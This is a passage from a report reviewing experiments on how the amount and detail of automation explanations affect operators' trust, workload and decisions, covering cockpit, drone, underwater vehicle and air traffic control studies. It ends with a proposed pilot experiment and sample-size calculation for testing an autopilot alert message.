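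The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of the fuller display | *d* without confidence labels | *d* with confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice more often | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Rejected wrong advice more often | No significant effect | No significant effect |
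| Leaned more towards agreeing | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Made correct decisions faster | 0.42 | Not significant |
| Reported lower workload | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Reported higher trust | 0.34 | Not significant |

The students had enough information to catch the program's errors. For example, if the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. But the students rejected no more wrong advice than before, so the whole benefit came from accepting correct advice more often.

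The confidence labels did not help overall either, although they were accurate. The program was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident. When it was less confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

A related experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the extra information from the recommendation. More information raised trust and lowered workload, but it improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

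Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) found that transparency did harm in an experiment reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four US Army aviators worked on four simulated cockpit tasks at once, while software estimated their workload and could take over a task. The software either took over by itself or left the decision to the aviator. A display showed the automation's state and reasons in only some sessions.

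The displays raised workload (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35) and made the aviators less efficient at managing their tasks. They also understood the situation less well and were worse at anticipating what would happen (p = 0.005, η² = 0.29). η² is the share of variation an effect accounts for, and 0.14 is conventionally considered large. Trust did not rise significantly. Letting the aviators decide when to hand over a task helped them understand the situation and rely on the automation appropriately. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing reasons only on demand or in selected phases of flight.

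The results probably differed because the students had more attention to spare than the aviators. The students had one decision to make at a time, and the explanation was about that decision. The aviators were already busy, and the display gave them something else to watch. The two experiments also differed in their participants, displays and measures, so comparing them cannot prove this. Explanations do not always harm operators at work. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on automated collision avoidance at sea, found effects on situation awareness and performance but not on workload.

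### How many reasons, and in how much detail

If attention is scarce, designers have to decide what to leave out. In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues studied this with a chat program that answers questions about remote underwater vehicles. An expert watched recorded missions and explained the vehicles' behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned the commentary into a tree of possible reasons. The answers therefore depended on the expert being right about the software.

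Twenty-one people who worked with such vehicles, split into three groups of seven, watched three videos in which an operator questioned the program. When the operator asked why a vehicle was spiralling upwards, the program's brief answer was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix. The detailed answer added that the fix was at the start of a survey and would improve the data.

| Explanation | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Trust |
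|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.9 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.3 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.0 | 68% |

Ratings of understanding were significantly higher for several brief reasons than for either alternative. The most detailed answers had the highest average trust, but that difference was not significant. A drawback of giving only one reason appeared in the second video, where the most likely reason changed as new data arrived, so viewers saw the program replace one explanation with another. Viewers who had seen all the possible reasons from the start had less cause for surprise.

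The study measured whether participants thought they understood the vehicles, but did not test whether they actually did. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. The participants already knew the field, so they may have learned nothing new from the detail. In Kulesza and colleagues' earlier study of song recommendations, people without special training did best with explanations that were both detailed and complete.

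*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examined the same choice with several drones flying at once. Seventy-eight people recruited online each watched one of five videos of a simulated search, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five.

In two of the videos, one drone correctly detected a person while another slowed down because of mist that was not there. Among the online viewers, 64% of those shown brief labels beside the drones on the map were aware of both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those shown detailed explanations. With about 16 viewers per video, this gap is only two or three people. The paper reports that 25% of those shown detailed explanations recognised the switch to tracking the person, which is hard to reconcile with the 48%.

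An operator can know what a system is doing and still miss its mistakes. With the brief labels, six of the seven experienced viewers knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one drone was wrong. In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven accepted the identification.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that people accepted many of the drones' errors, and concluded that explanations made them more likely to do so. But no group watched without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations caused this. Workload ratings rose when two drones acted at once and one was wrong. The ratings were almost the same with brief labels (median 86) as with detailed explanations (84.5).

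The interface also involved trade-offs that a choice of length does not settle:

- Putting camera images inside the explanation saved viewers from looking back and forth across the screen, but some then looked at those images instead of the live video.
- Giving details only when a drone's confidence was low reduced clutter, but it removed the evidence when a drone was confident and wrong, as with the false mist.
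- Giving priority to the most important events could leave operators unaware of the others.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Some designers try to get operators to accept a machine by making it work the way the operators do. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested this approach with 16 air traffic controllers in Ireland, most of whom handled aircraft in cruise. The controllers first worked without help to resolve simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close. About three weeks later they faced the same conflicts, which Westin had disguised by rotating the traffic patterns and renaming the exit points.

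This time a supposed automated adviser proposed a solution, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. All the solutions were safe. Half were recordings of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

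The controllers clearly favoured their own style (p = 0.005 for acceptance), but they rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. The published total of 512 solutions is twice what 16 runs per controller would give, perhaps because they repeated the runs under two rules for what happened when the 15 seconds ran out.

To show that the controllers were prejudiced against machines, Westin would have had to present the same recordings under a different label. A follow-up did this with five controllers, who were told that some advice came from a colleague. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires. Their decisions did not reflect this preference, but five people are too few to rule out a prejudice.

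The controllers' inconsistency is a better-supported explanation. Westin analysed how controllers had solved the same conflict four times and found that they tended to keep to a general approach, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied the details, such as whether to turn it left or right and by how much. A controller could therefore reject their own earlier solution because they would now solve the conflict differently.

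A quarter of the controllers' own safe solutions failed the test, so a rejection does not show that the advice was bad or that its explanation failed. This also matters for model reconciliation, because even a perfect record of what an operator did last month may not match what they expect today.

The higher acceptance rate did not come from safer advice, either. Westin warns that people can accept and trust a system fitted to them regardless of how well it performs. The experiment included no unsafe advice, so it does not show whether controllers would have accepted dangerous advice that matched their own style.

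### A test plan for one message

Pizziol and colleagues, for example, proposed the message "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent" but never tested it. A test could measure whether the message helps pilots recover when the autopilot levels off during a descent, and whether it misleads them when the autopilot has false information.

Half the pilots, chosen at random, see the full message. The other half see only "Level-off", in the same place, size and colour and for the same length of time. If they saw no alert, any benefit of the full message might come from catching the pilots' attention and not from the explanation. All pilots receive the same training.

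Each pilot flies two descents, and half the pilots fly them in the reverse order. In one, the aircraft is close to its speed limit, and the right response is to select a lower speed. In the other, the speed sensor has stuck at a high reading, so the message accurately reports the autopilot's reason, but the reason is false. A pilot who believes it and selects a lower speed will slow the aircraft without changing the reading. The right response is to notice that the standby instrument shows a different speed, disconnect the autopilot and continue the descent by hand.

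The main measure is whether the pilot begins the right response within 30 seconds. A program can score this from the flight log without any record of which message the pilot saw. The researchers also record response time, workload and trust. They count pilots who never respond correctly as taking more than 30 seconds, because averaging only the successful pilots' times would leave out the failures.

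**Sample size.** To compare success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of pilots needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. At the National Academies panel, the psychologist Robert Hoffman warned that with a large sample, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, so the researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

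| | Speed really is high | Speed reading is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed success with the plain alert | 45% | 50% |
| Difference to detect | A rise to 75% | A fall to 25% |
| Pilots needed per group | 38 | 55 |

The 45% comes from Peysakhovich's experiment, in which seven of 16 pilots began the right recovery within 30 seconds. The 50% is a guess, which a small trial should check first. Since every pilot flies both cases, the experiment needs the larger number, 110 pilots. A few may slow down early and never encounter the problem, as happened in the 10-pilot experiment, so allowing for a 10% loss brings the total to 124.

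This is far more participants than most of the experiments above used. Researchers often need fewer participants because they test each person both with and without the explanation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calculated that 73 students were enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43 with this design. The design works for a long series of similar choices, but a pilot who has already experienced one unexpected levelling-off will be watching for the next. For the same reason, the researchers should also report the first descent separately.

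Even a test with 55 pilots per group would be too small to show that the message is harmless. If exactly half of each group handled the stuck sensor correctly, the 95% confidence interval would still include a drop in the success rate from the message of up to 19 percentage points. Ruling out a drop of more than 10 points would take about 190 pilots per group.
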